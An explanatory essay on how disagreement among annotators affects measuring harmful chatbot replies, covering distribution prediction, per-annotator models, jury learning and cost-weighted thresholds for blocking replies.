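*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), explains why a larger sample would not by itself make rates of harmful replies from different evaluators comparable. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that reports survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Rates of harmful replies are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and each evaluator measures it accurately. A company that reports a 2% rate from one evaluator therefore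 hasn't shown that its chatbot is safer than a rival that got a 5% rate from another evaluator.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

A system could instead predict the distribution of labels. Rather than labeling a reply "safe", it would predict that 40% of annotators would call it unsafe. The 2023 competition scored such predictions by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes and is lowest when the prediction matches the actual split. If 40% of annotators chose the minority label, predicting 40% for that label scores 0.67, and predicting 1% scores 1.85.

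On about 10,000 tweets about the pandemic, Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election, the best systems had a cross-entropy of 0.472 (lower is better), compared with 7.385 for a baseline that always gave the most common label. That gap exaggerates the progress, because the baseline was completely certain every time and cross-entropy heavily penalizes certainty. The methods are hard to rank because the top two systems were trained on the actual split in annotators' labels, but so were some of the worst, and none of the seven best teams fully described its system in a publication.

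Another approach is to model each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes a classifier that processes a text once and predicts a separate label for each annotator. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that predicts individual ratings, identifies which group a text targets, and estimates how members of that group would rate it. The system was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much annotators would differ. The paper also found that questions about people's online experiences could replace much of the demographic information, which some annotators might not want to give.

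The PluriHarms data show a similar benefit. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100 when it was given that person's other ratings, and by about 25 when it was given only averages. But most annotators label too few items for a system to learn their views well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotion and sentiment, this consistently did better than modelling people one by one.

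The third Learning with Disagreements competition included a separate task of predicting each annotator's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best teams all predicted individual labels first and then combined these into a distribution. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference.

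The gains were sometimes small. On irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The 2025 competition also covered sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, but not harm. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these systems would predict the views of a new user.

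### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) use predictions about individuals to reach a single decision. They trained their system on the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. It works rather like a film recommendation service, learning from each person's past ratings and those of similar people.

The operator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the median result and the share of juries that would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the result.

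On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the jury system's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version that used only annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using information about the individual. The ordinary classifier's average error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and the jury system reduced it to 0.65.

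For comments with ten real annotators, the system's predictions of the panel's average rating were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. The system had an advantage because it had information about which ten people were on the panel, so the result doesn't show that it would better predict the average view of a whole population.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. There was no correct answer to compare the new verdicts with, so this result is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but not that the moderators' juries were better. The jurors' votes are also only a program's predictions, which might surprise the people they are meant to represent.

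### Allow or block?

Even if labels record disagreement, a deployed system still has to allow a reply or block it. Gordon and colleagues accepted the same constraint for sites that moderate comments before they developed juries. Even a classifier that perfectly predicts how annotators split will make decisions that many users dislike.

But the system can use the split to make the decision. Suppose a company thinks that showing a reply to someone who finds it unsafe is three times as bad as withholding it from someone who finds it acceptable. If a share s of users would find it unsafe, the company should block the reply when

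3s > 1 − s

that is, when more than 25% would object. It would then block the antibiotics reply, which has a 40% minority against it, although the majority label is "safe". With only the majority label, the company could not tell this reply from one that 2% of people object to.

Three labels per item are too few for such a rule. In 22% of cases, all three annotators would call the antibiotics reply safe, and the company would see no sign of a dispute. Aroyo and colleagues leave open how many annotators a conversation needs. A company could save money by collecting three labels for every item and more only where those differ, but it would still miss disputes where the first three annotators happened to agree.

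Many systems also have more than two options. A chatbot can add a warning, and a website can send disputed comments to a human moderator first. If a company has a clear written policy and its annotators disagree only because they occasionally misapply it, a majority label is usually enough. Otherwise someone has to choose whose view counts, and a jury makes that choice explicit. The choice can still be unfair, since a company could keep changing the jury until it got the verdicts it wanted. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only for juries used by "a well-intentioned actor".
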